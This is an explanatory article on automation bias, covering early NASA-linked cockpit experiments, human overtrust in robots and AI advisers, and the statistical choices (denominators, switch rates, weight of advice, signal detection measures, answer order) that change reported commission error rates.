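# Measuring automation bias when robots and decision aids give wrong advice

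## What is automation bias, and what is a commission error?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing other information. Psychologists working with NASA began to study it under that name in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work of flying aircraft. Researchers now also study it in medicine, in industrial control rooms and in how people interact with robots. They commonly measure it by planting wrong advice in a task and counting how often people act on it.

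In one early case, professional pilots flew a simulator from Los Angeles to San Francisco using displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the crew alerting system, a screen that lists engine faults, showed a false engine fire message. Before the flight, the pilots had been reminded that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

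### Errors of commission and omission

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, defined automation bias as the errors people make when they "rely on automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A cue is any signal that bears on a decision, and a heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as a pilot reading the alert and skipping the other indicators. This usually does no harm, because the alert is right. Since a person can have the habit for years without making an error, it is clearer to call the habit automation bias and treat the errors as signs of it. The habit shows only when the system fails, so experimenters have to arrange failures.

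A commission error is acting on an automated system's advice when the advice is wrong. A driver makes one by following the navigation system's directions past a no-entry sign into a one-way street. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not report it, as when the driver of a tall van hits a low bridge that the navigation system did not flag.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on several years of this research, describes two ways people make commission errors. They follow a directive without checking it against other information, or they follow it despite information that contradicts it. The driver who turned into the one-way street may never have looked at the sign, or may have read it and believed the navigation system instead. An observer who records only the turn cannot tell which happened.

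### Compliance, reliance, complacency and overtrust

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warning systems, distinguished two ways of depending on them. Compliance means doing what the system recommends, and reliance means taking no action because the system reports no problem. A driver complies with the oil-pressure light by stopping when it comes on, and relies on it by continuing to drive while it is off. Both are normally sensible. A commission error is compliance with wrong advice, and an omission error is reliance on a system that has missed something.

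The distinction matters because compliance and reliance can change independently. A driver whose oil light often comes on for no reason learns to ignore it, but can still trust it when it is off. If the light often fails to come on, the driver has reason to check the oil even when it is off, but still has no reason to ignore it when it is on. A single score for "dependence on the light" would not distinguish these cases. Meyer was writing about alarms, but "compliance" can also describe following a decision aid's recommendation or a robot's request, whether or not it is right. Some authors use "reliance" for any dependence on a system, so a published reliance rate may count people who did what the system recommended.

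Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, in *Overtrusting robots*, describe complacency as becoming less vigilant about a system that still needs watching. A control-room operator who no longer checks a pump because the software has run it well for months is complacent, even if the pump never fails. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency to having several tasks at once, when manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Researchers had typically treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects, and the review proposed one model for both. The two overlap because an operator who has stopped watching will miss whatever the software misses, which is an omission error. A commission error further requires that the person notice the software's advice and act on it.

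Overtrust is trusting a system to do more than it can. For example, a driver who falls asleep at the wheel of a car that can only keep its lane overtrusts the car. Aroyo and colleagues cite an account based on risk, in which an overtrusting person underestimates how likely a robot is to fail, how serious a failure would be, or both. They distinguish overtrust from complacency because the overtrusting person actively assumes that the system can do more than it can.

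They also describe automation bias as thinking that technology is more capable than it really is, which makes it nearly a synonym for overtrust. The definition Mosier and Skitka used doesn't require this belief. A tired pilot can follow an alert to save effort, even with a low opinion of the alerting system. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical paper, also separates a "cognitive heuristic account" from an "overtrust account".

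### The founding experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported what Aviation Today called the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights on a personal computer, and each flight lasted a little over eight minutes. Only half the students had an automated aid.

In the NASA report, Skitka described a screen divided into quarters. In one, the student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a constantly moving target, which took most of the student's attention. Another showed a map, and the student had to press a button matching the marker's colour whenever the aircraft passed a marked waypoint. A third showed gauges. The student had to press a gauge's button when that gauge entered its red zone, or a reset button when three did so together. The last showed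 the aid's messages, which announced each event and recommended a response, but unaided students got no messages.

The flights contained 100 events. The aid was right on 88 of them, displayed nothing on six, and on another six recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. These last six were wrong-advice trials, in which the experimenter has made the advice incorrect. The experimenters told the aided students beforehand that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, but that all the other instruments were always accurate. After the flights, all of those students correctly recalled that the instruments were accurate, so they knew where on the screen to find the right answer each time.

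The students still followed the aid's wrong directives on an average of 3.92 of the six occasions, or 65 per cent. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six.

Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41 per cent), and students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). Any button press counted as noticing the event, even a wrong one, so this measures attention more than skill. Skitka gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65 per cent when discussing the results, but 2.44 misses out of six is an accuracy of 59 per cent, which matches the 41 per cent error rate that Aviation Today took from the published study.

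The omission figure is stronger evidence than the commission figure because it can be compared with the performance of people who had no aid. The same gauges entered the same red zones in both groups, but only the aided group missed many of them. The 65 per cent commission figure has no unaided baseline. Skitka reasoned that nobody can make a commission error without an aid to follow, and offered the figure as a description of how common such errors were. The group totals give some indication of what a baseline would have been. Unaided students averaged 71.85 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and 5.82 on the six unannounced ones. Their overall score of 83.68 fits only if they also scored six out of six on the events where the aided group received wrong directives. Either the unaided students never pressed a wrong button at those moments, or Skitka credited them with a correct response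 because they had no directive to follow.

Across all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for students without it. Skitka and colleagues wrote in the published abstract that people without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of the events that the aid missed. On the ordinary events, the aid raised the average from about 72 correct responses to 83. An aid that is right most of the time can therefore improve a person's total score while causing errors that the person would rarely have made alone.

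On average, the students guessed that the aid's directives were correct 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They underrated the aid and still followed its recommendations, so a general overestimate of its reliability cannot explain the errors. This is the best reason in the early work to distinguish automation bias from overtrust.

Skitka offered other explanations in an interview with Aviation Today and in the published study. People choose whatever takes the least mental effort. They work less hard and feel less responsible when they share a task with a group, and they may treat a computer as a member of the group. They also defer to authorities, and can see a computer as one.

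The questionnaire gives some support to the idea about responsibility. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints followed more of the wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match), as did those who believed the aid made them more accurate (0.59). Students who guessed that bad directives were more frequent followed fewer of them (−0.44). But students answered the questionnaire after the flights, and a student who obeyed a wrong directive without checking would not have learned it was wrong, so a high opinion of the aid could be a result of the errors as well as a cause.

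In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether training removes the effect seen in students with a few minutes of practice. Their participants were professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The false engine-fire message was one of the events in their simulated flights. This event also had no unaided comparison, since a pilot without an alerting system would have had no message to obey. The shutdowns look like errors because the pilots described a standard in the questionnaire that they had not applied in the simulator.

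Aviation Today also described a study by other researchers that did have a comparison group. In that study, 25 per cent of the pilots using paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of the crews whose equipment sensed the engine's condition automatically.

In their 1996 summary of parallel studies with students and commercial pilots, Mosier and colleagues reported that people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made significantly fewer errors. Participants reported this feeling themselves. Careful people may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case telling a careless pilot that he is accountable would help less than the result suggests.

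### What a robot adds

The aids in these experiments were text on a screen, next to the instruments that contradicted it. A robot also has a body and often a voice, and it may appear to hold a role such as guide, tutor or receptionist. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on the ethics of social robots, argues that a robot appears to its users both as a social peer and as a calculating computer, and that this combination gives it unusual authority. Aroyo and colleagues similarly argue that a human-like robot invites a kind of trust that a robot arm in a car factory does not. These arguments about what people are likely to feel need experiments to support them.

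Some existing evidence points to limits. A robot's looks might matter less than the task.

*Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021) reviews earlier studies in which people complied with robots mainly on functional tasks, where the robot has a concrete goal or makes a quantitative judgement, and much less on social questions. They also tended to go along with a robot when they were unsure what to do and resist it otherwise.

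A robot can also direct people through physical space. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish trust in the quality of a robot's information from trust in its physical capabilities, and a person following a robot guide may need both. The robot's advice is also harder to check. The students could compare a message with a gauge a few centimetres away, but a visitor in an unfamiliar building may have only a sign on the wall. When Robinette and colleagues staged an emergency, people tended to follow a robot that had already malfunctioned instead of the emergency signs.

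Robots that move and speak often give directive counselling, which is advice that tells a person which action to take, rather than information the person must weigh. "Follow me to the exit" is directive counselling, while a floor plan with the exits marked is information. Screens can give directive counselling too. The students' aid recommended particular button presses, whereas the pilots' message only announced a fire, and the pilots had to decide what to do. Following a wrong directive takes one step, but to act on wrong information a person must first accept it and then choose a response, and the error may lie in either step.

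Many robot experiments also use a method called Wizard of Oz, in which a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe acts by itself. Researchers can then decide exactly when the robot gives wrong advice, much as Skitka and colleagues scheduled the failures of their decision aid.

Evidence of automation bias has also accumulated in work with generative AI since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. It also mentions a proposal that organisations run "reliance drills" to find out whether their staff depend too heavily on AI systems, which could make planted errors a routine part of office work.

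## How are commission errors counted?

A person who receives advice before answering can follow right advice, reject right advice, follow wrong advice, or reject wrong advice. Following wrong advice is a commission error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, calls this over-reliance and calls rejecting right advice under-reliance.

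Commission errors are easy to count, but the count means little without a denominator, and researchers use different ones. The same errors can therefore be reported as 3 per cent or as 20 per cent.

### Compliance with right and wrong advice

Imagine an airport screener who checks 100 bags with a decision aid that recommends either "search" or "pass". The aid is right on 80 bags and wrong on 20. The screener follows 72 of the right recommendations and 10 of the wrong ones. Three rates describe this:

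- **Overall compliance** is the number of recommendations followed divided by the number given. Here it is 82/100, or 82 per cent.
- **Compliance on wrong-advice trials** is the number of wrong recommendations followed divided by the number of wrong recommendations. Here it is 10/20, or 50 per cent.
- **The compliance gap** is compliance with right advice minus compliance with wrong advice. Here it is 90 per cent minus 50 per cent, or 40 percentage points.

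Overall compliance is a poor guide to error because it depends on how often the aid is right. A perfect screener, who followed every right recommendation and rejected every wrong one, would comply 80 per cent of the time with this aid. If the first screener moved to an aid that was right on 95 bags in 100, and still followed right and wrong recommendations at the same rates, overall compliance would rise from 82 to 88 per cent.

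Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, reported both overall compliance and compliance with wrong advice. Their 126 participants moved a ship around a screen and watched six other ships, one of which was either hunting or shadowing the participant's ship. From the sixth move of a trial, a decision aid highlighted the ship it ranked as most likely to be hostile. Participants named the highlighted ship on 87 per cent of all trials and on 71 per cent of trials where the aid was wrong (95 per cent confidence interval 65 to 77).

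The aid was right 87 per cent of the time, and participants also followed its advice 87 per cent of the time overall. Patton and colleagues compared the aid's reliability with the 71 per cent compliance on trials where it was wrong. They concluded that participants were not always agreeing blindly, and were not just matching their agreement to the aid's success rate. A more direct comparison is between compliance with wrong advice and compliance with right advice. They did not report the latter, but it must have been about 89 per cent to produce the overall rate of 87 per cent. Participants therefore distinguished right advice from wrong only slightly, with a gap of about 18 percentage points.

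Two features of the experiment weaken the 71 per cent figure. Each participant completed 16 trials with the aid, so a typical participant saw only about two wrong recommendations. The researchers also did not plant the errors, which occurred when an innocent ship happened to move like a hostile one. An unaided person would probably have suspected the innocent ship on those trials too.

### Counting only changed answers

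Compliance rates include people who would have given the recommended answer anyway. A screener who already thinks a bag is safe and then reads "pass" has complied, but the aid did not change the decision. Some experimenters therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice. They can then calculate a switch rate, the share of cases in which a person changes their first answer to the recommended one.

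A switch counts as a commission error when someone changes a correct first answer to match a wrong recommendation. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) called this a negative consultation in their medical review *Automation bias* and proposed it as the measure of automation bias. It excludes errors that people had already made before seeing the advice.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a fuller scheme by Schemmer and colleagues, based on whether the first answer and the advice were right. Someone who starts out right and gets wrong advice either keeps the answer (correct self-reliance) or changes it (over-reliance). Someone who starts out wrong and gets right advice either changes the answer (correct AI reliance) or keeps it (incorrect self-reliance). The scheme has no category for trials on which the first answer and the advice agree, because a person who keeps that answer might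 be following the advice or ignoring it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds the same restriction into a formula. It uses "reliance" for any dependence on the AI, and defines it as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

This γ still combines right and wrong advice. To get a commission error rate, a researcher has to calculate γ using only the trials on which the AI was wrong.

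### Three denominators

An error count can be divided by all trials, by the wrong-advice trials, or by the wrong-advice trials on which the person was first correct. A simple product connects the three:

errors per trial = share of trials with wrong advice × share of those on which the person was first correct × switch rate on those

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI was wrong in 23 per cent of cases. In 13 per cent of all cases, the AI was wrong but the person's own answer was right, and people switched to the AI's answer in 20 per cent of those cases.

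Combining these averages gives a rough rate for each denominator. The switches make up 2.6 per cent of all cases, 11 per cent of cases with wrong advice, and 20 per cent of cases in which the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. A plain compliance rate would be much higher, at about 55 per cent of cases with wrong advice, because it would also count the 10 per cent of all cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong. This assumes, as Berger and colleagues do, that people keep an answer the AI agrees with.

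If the denominator is all trials, an experimenter can lower the commission error rate by adding trials with correct advice. In Skitka's simulated flights, for example, dividing the errors by all 100 events lowers the rate from 65 per cent to 3.9 per cent.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also reports the figure of 3.9 per cent. The study compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. After most of their first answers, they received an identification from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could confirm or change their answer. The researchers made half of these identifications wrong.

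Kahn and colleagues' main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These totals must include trials with right advice, because the researchers also use them to calculate how often people rejected right advice. They also fitted a regression model to the wrong-advice trials alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. The estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Both are about twice the rates in the main comparison, though the cadets' rate is still less than half the public's.

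Dividing by trials on which the person was first correct would probably also change the comparison between cadets and the public. There were only two possible answers, so only a person who started out right could switch to a wrong recommendation. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. If first answers in the main rounds were about as accurate, cadets gave up a correct answer roughly 11 per cent of the time and the public roughly 35 per cent. These estimates are crude, since the practice rounds had no time limit and gave feedback, but they suggest that the two groups differ by more than the published percentages indicate. The difference may also need a different interpretation, because someone who is only guessing loses very little by accepting another answer.

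The definition of "following" also affects the results. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it. A cadet whose first answer already matched the right advice could not switch to it, so the coding appears to count that cadet as rejecting it. Using this definition, they reported that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and concluded that people discount right advice more often than they accept wrong advice.

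The totals support this reading. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, about 524 trials should have had AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet's first answer. The reported total is 516. About 258 of those would have had right advice, so the 229 recorded rejections would mean that cadets refused right advice nearly nine times in ten. It is much more likely that in most of those 229 trials the cadet already agreed with the advice.

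**Pathologists.** In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true value, because one way of sequencing tumour DNA requires that proportion of tumour cells.

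The experts made 560 estimates with the AI. In 38 of these, called negative consultations, the expert went from right to wrong on the AI's advice, and in another 29 the expert went from wrong to right. Rosbach and colleagues reported an automation bias rate of 7 per cent, which is 38 divided by all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI was right. All 28 experts saw every image, so each image that the AI placed on the wrong side of the threshold would add 28 wrong-advice trials. The rate on those trials would be 27 per cent if there were five such images and 14 per cent if there were ten.

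Some of the 38 switches may also have been unrelated to the AI. An expert who estimates 27 per cent one week might estimate 23 per cent two weeks later without any advice, and this would count as a negative consultation if the AI was wrong about that image. A second group that made both estimates unaided would have shown how often this happens, but the study did not have one.

| Group | Errors as a share of all trials | Of wrong-advice trials | Of wrong-advice trials on which the person was first correct |
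|---|---|---|---|
| Ten datasets (Berger and colleagues) | 2.6% | 11% | 20% |
| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | 3.9% | 8.3%, adjusted | about 11%, estimated |
| Public (Kahn and colleagues) | 9.0% | 18.2%, adjusted | about 35%, estimated |
| Pathology experts (Rosbach and colleagues) | 7% | not reported | not reported |

It can be reasonable to compare figures within a column, although the tasks differ, but comparing them across columns is a mistake. This mistake is easy to make when an abstract gives only a percentage. Rosbach and colleagues observed that their 7 per cent falls within the 6 to 11 per cent range that Goddard's review found in other medical specialties, and took this as a sign that automation bias is fairly robust across settings. This agreement is informative only if the earlier studies used the same denominator. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*,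 for example, cites a study in which clinicians gave up their own correct decision for wrong computer advice "in 6% of cases", but it is unclear from that wording whether the cases include those in which the advice was correct.

Some studies report how much accuracy changes after the advice, which is not the same as a switch rate. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* (2025), participants' accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points after they saw wrong AI feedback, and by 9.6 points among students. These are net figures, so a fall of 4.8 points could mean that 5 per cent of answers went from right to wrong and almost none improved, or that 15 per cent got worse and 10 per cent got better, perhaps because the feedback made people look at the image again. The net fall is therefore a minimum for the share of answers that went from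 right to wrong.

**Numerical answers.** If the answer is a number, a person can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice. A weight of 0 means no movement, and 1 means complete adoption. A pathologist who first estimates 20 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 40 per cent and settles on 30 per cent has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues adjusted the measure to stay between 0 and 1 and found an average of 0.51.

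They also used regression to estimate how much weight the experts gave to the AI's estimate and to their own. When the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 and the expert's own 0.26. When the AI was further from the truth, the weights were 0.30 and 0.64. This difference corresponds to the compliance gap. The experts still moved towards bad advice, though less than towards good advice.

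A weight can also show a difference that a count misses. Half of the estimates had a 10-second countdown, and there were 19 negative consultations both with and without it. But the average weight of advice was higher with the countdown, at 0.54 against 0.48. The final estimates in those negative consultations were also further from the truth, by an average of 28 percentage points compared with 19.

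### Correcting for people who would have erred anyway

If participants answer only once, after seeing the advice, researchers cannot observe whether it changed their answer. Some of those who chose the recommended wrong answer would have chosen it without the advice. Researchers can estimate how many by having a comparison group answer the same questions unaided.

Let p0 be the share of unaided people who choose the particular wrong option that the system recommends to the others, and let p1 be the share who choose it when the system recommends it. Suppose that a share f of the advised people simply take the advice. The rest, 1 − f, ignore it and answer as they would have done unaided, so a share p0 of them choose the wrong option anyway. Then:

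p1 = f + (1 − f) × p0

Solving for f gives:

f = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

If 15 per cent of people choose the wrong option unaided and 45 per cent choose it when advised to, then f, the share who follow the advice, is (0.45 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or about 0.35. In a group of 100 advised people, about 35 follow the advice. The other 65 answer for themselves, and about 10 of them choose the wrong option anyway, which makes 45 in total.

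Subtracting p0 from p1 gives 30 per cent, the share of people who gave the wrong answer only because of the advice. The other five or so followers would have chosen the same option without it. A hospital can use the difference between p1 and p0 to measure how many errors a decision aid adds, but a psychologist who wants to know how many people handed the decision over to the aid needs f.

The formula assumes that people who do not follow the advice answer as they would unaided. But advice that looks wrong might prompt people to check more carefully than they would alone. Fewer than 15 per cent of the non-followers would then choose the wrong option, and the true f would be higher than 0.35. Followers may also differ from non-followers. If the people who follow the advice are those who find the question hard, the non-followers are better than average at it, and the formula again underestimates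 f. As long as the advice has no effect on non-followers, f must lie between p1 − p0 and p1, or between 0.30 and 0.45 in this example, however much the two groups differ.

The baseline, p0, also has to be the rate at which unaided people choose the recommended wrong option, not their overall error rate. Suppose a question has four options and unaided people get it wrong 45 per cent of the time, with errors spread evenly over the three wrong options. Then p0 for any one wrong option is 0.15. A researcher who put 0.45 into the formula instead would find an f of zero and conclude that nobody had followed the advice.

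Berger and colleagues used the same form of calculation for the datasets in which different people worked with and without the AI. For each case, they divided the actual change by the potential for change, which was the share of unaided people who disagreed with the AI. If the rate was negative because people moved away from the AI's answer, they set it to zero. This probably makes the averages slightly too high, because chance variation raises some rates and lowers others, and replacing negative rates with zero removes some of the lowering.

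Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, reasoned in a similar way without the formula. Students studied a picture of an object made of toy bricks, then looked for it among 48 objects around a room while wearing an augmented-reality headset. In some trials the headset showed an arrow pointing towards the target, in others a small map marking its position, and in others a picture of it (an icon) that stayed in view. For 28 of the students, the cue was wrong on 17 per cent of the trials. On those trials a similar object stood in the target's place, so the correct response was to report the target missing.

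With the icon, students made errors on about 60 per cent of the wrong-cue trials, compared with about 30 per cent of trials with no cue. Warden and colleagues attributed about half of the 60 per cent to automation bias and the rest to the students' own fallible judgement. With the same numbers, the formula gives an f of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. On this account, 43 students in 100 would follow the cue, and 17 of the other 57 would make an error unaided. Followers would then account for about 70 per cent of the errors, although removing the cue would prevent only half of all the errors.

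But the inputs are uncertain. Warden and colleagues also report accuracy of 65 per cent unaided and 43 per cent on the wrong-cue trials with the icon. These figures imply error rates of 35 and 57 per cent, and an f of 0.34.

A bigger problem is that the 30 per cent baseline is a general error rate for unaided search, whereas p0 should be the rate at which unaided students choose the similar object when the target is missing. That rate could easily be higher, because the students had to compare the object with a picture they had seen for only five seconds. If it were 50 per cent, f would fall to 0.20. The icon also continued to show the real target, which was no longer in the room, and never recommended the wrong object. A student who chose the similar object may have compared the two carelessly, which is different from acting on a wrong recommendation.

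The arrow is a better test because it pointed directly at the wrong object. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent when the arrow was right to 13 per cent when it was wrong. Even with a baseline error rate of 50 per cent, f would be 0.74. The researchers' broad conclusion that students followed the arrow far more than the icon does not depend on the exact baseline. However, each student saw only two wrong cues of each type.

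The hostile-intent study has no baseline for the ships that the aid wrongly highlighted, but the formula can still give a range for f. In earlier experiments with the same task, unaided people were right about half the time. If their errors were spread evenly over the five innocent ships, p0 would be 0.10 and f would be 0.68. If all their errors fell on the ship that the aid would have highlighted, p0 would be 0.50 and f would be 0.42. The second case is extreme, but p0 is probably well above 0.10 because the aid and the participants relied on the same movements. The 71 per cent is therefore likely to overstate how many people were simply doing what the aid recommended.

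### Signal detection measures

People can make many commission errors because they cannot tell good advice from bad, or because they accept most advice whatever its quality. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. The theory describes tasks such as watching a radar screen, where an operator must decide whether a faint mark is an aircraft (the signal) or interference (the noise). As *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) explains, reporting a real signal is a hit and failing to report it is a miss. When there is only noise, reporting a signal is a false alarm and reporting nothing is a correct rejection.

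Berger and colleagues apply this to advice by treating right advice as the signal. Following right advice is then a hit, and following wrong advice is a false alarm. The hit rate (H) is compliance with right advice, and the false alarm rate (F) is compliance with wrong advice. Two measures follow:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of zero means the person follows right and wrong advice equally often, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means the person tends to accept advice, and a positive c means the person tends to reject it. "Bias" in this technical sense is a general leaning towards yes or no, which can be sensible if the advice is usually right.

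| | Follows right advice (H) | Follows wrong advice (F) | Gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The airport screener | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| A cautious screener | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| A screener who tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| A very compliant screener | 99% | 59% | 40 points | 2.10 | −1.28 |
| Ship task (Patton and colleagues) | 89% | 71% | 18 points | 0.67 | −0.89 |
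| Ten datasets (Berger and colleagues) | 34% | 20% | 14 points | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The airport screener makes five times as many commission errors as the cautious screener, but the two are equally good at telling right advice from wrong and differ only in how readily they accept it. The coin-tosser has the same commission error rate as the airport screener but cannot tell right advice from wrong. The very compliant screener has the same 40-point gap between following right and wrong advice as the first two screeners, but a much higher d′, because following 99 per cent of right advice rather than 90 per cent is a large step on the normal curve.

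In the last two rows, calculated from the published averages, people appear inclined to accept advice in the ship task and to reject it in the ten datasets, but much of this difference could come from the denominators. Berger and colleagues counted only cases where the person's own answer differed from the AI's. Patton and colleagues counted every trial, including trials where the participant would have chosen the highlighted ship anyway, which raises both H and F.

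Counting every trial also affects what d′ means. Consider a screener who never looks at the aid and is right on 80 per cent of bags. With two possible answers, the screener agrees with 80 per cent of the right recommendations and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.68. This could be mistaken for skill at judging the aid's advice, but it reflects only skill at judging bags. Calculating d′ only from trials where the person's own judgement differed from the advice avoids this problem, but the researcher has to know what the person thought before the advice appeared, or estimate it from an unaided group.

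Small numbers cause a further difficulty. Experimenters usually plant only a few errors, so that participants keep believing in the system, and many participants then follow all of the wrong advice or none of it. The z of 0 or 100 per cent is infinite, so d′ cannot be calculated for those people. One alternative is A′, a measure of sensitivity that does not assume a normal curve and runs from 0.5 (no discrimination) to 1 (perfect discrimination). When H is at least as large as F, its usual formula is:

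A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

A person who follows all of the right advice and one of two wrong recommendations has an A′ of 0.875; rejecting both wrong recommendations would raise it to 1. The search task had two wrong-advice trials per person and the ship task had about two, so a single answer can change an individual's score by that much. The group averages are therefore more trustworthy than any ranking of individuals.

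## How does the set-up of an experiment change the count?

A researcher can raise or lower a commission error rate without changing the advice or the people who receive it. Four choices have a large effect: whether participants answer before they see the advice, how often and when the advice fails, the order in which participants work with and without it, and which trials the researcher scores.

### Answering before or after the advice

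Asking for an answer before showing the advice lets a researcher count how often participants switch answers, but it also changes the task. Participants who have already worked through the evidence have an opinion to compare with the advice, and perhaps a reason to defend that opinion, while those who see the advice first might never form an independent one.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, compared judging before and after seeing an AI's advice. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants in three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards the same verdict. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and participants could confirm the rating or change it to high, medium or low. One group saw the AI's rating first and gave their own judgement once it was no longer on the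 screen. The other group judged first and then saw the rating. The AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

Only 25 of the 150 participants (17 per cent) confirmed the wrong rating. Of the 76 who saw the rating first, 15 confirmed it (20 per cent), as did 10 of the 74 who judged first (14 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The two groups differed much more in the judgements they made without the AI on the screen. Among people who had not yet seen the wrong rating, 66 per cent judged the third case correctly, compared with 37 per cent of those who had seen it. When the people who judged first then saw the rating, the number with a correct answer fell from 49 to 32. Only 10 people in that group confirmed the AI's rating, so at least seven of those who gave up a correct answer must have moved to "medium", which Agudo and colleagues scored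 as neither compliant nor correct. In both groups, more than 40 per cent of participants chose "medium" when they could see the wrong rating. Counting only full agreement with the AI therefore misses part of its influence.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used clearer evidence and three wrong ratings. Compliance again barely depended on the order. Of those who saw the ratings first, 24 per cent followed at least one wrong rating, compared with 21 per cent of those who judged first. But the order did affect how participants judged guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing the wrong rating first moved their judgements about 10 points towards it. When the evidence suggested innocence, the average was 28 among people who had already seen the wrong rating and 18 among those who had not. When the evidence suggested guilt, the averages were 71 and 80.

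Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a larger effect on whether participants followed the advice. The 240 participants, trainee teachers at a Chinese university, read descriptions of classroom situations and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. They were randomly assigned to three groups. Two groups received AI recommendations for 12 situations, half of them wrong, and the third worked without AI. In one situation, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The wrong recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and suggested calling on pupils at random.

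When the recommendation was wrong, trainees who answered before seeing it ended up with both its plan and its reason 26 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for trainees who saw it first. Accuracy on these items was 54 per cent for those who answered first and 37 per cent for the others.

When the recommendation was right, the two groups did almost equally well, at 65 and 66 per cent. This is evidence that answering first does not simply make people stubborn, since stubborn trainees would have rejected good advice too. Those who answered first changed a wrong answer to the right one on about 20 per cent of the items with right advice. However, the estimated difference between the groups is imprecise, and Yan's confidence interval does not rule out some loss of accuracy from answering first. The procedures also differed in more than order, because only the trainees who saw the recommendation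 first had to reread the situation before giving a final answer.

Switches could be measured only for the trainees who answered before they saw the advice. On items with wrong advice, they changed a right answer to a wrong one 10 per cent of the time. Their final answers matched the wrong recommendation on 26 per cent of these items, so at least 15 of those percentage points came from trainees who were already wrong before they saw it. Their accuracy after the advice implies that no more than about 64 per cent of their first answers were right, so they changed at least 16 per cent of those right answers to wrong ones. The other group gave no first answers, so these figures cannot be calculated for it.

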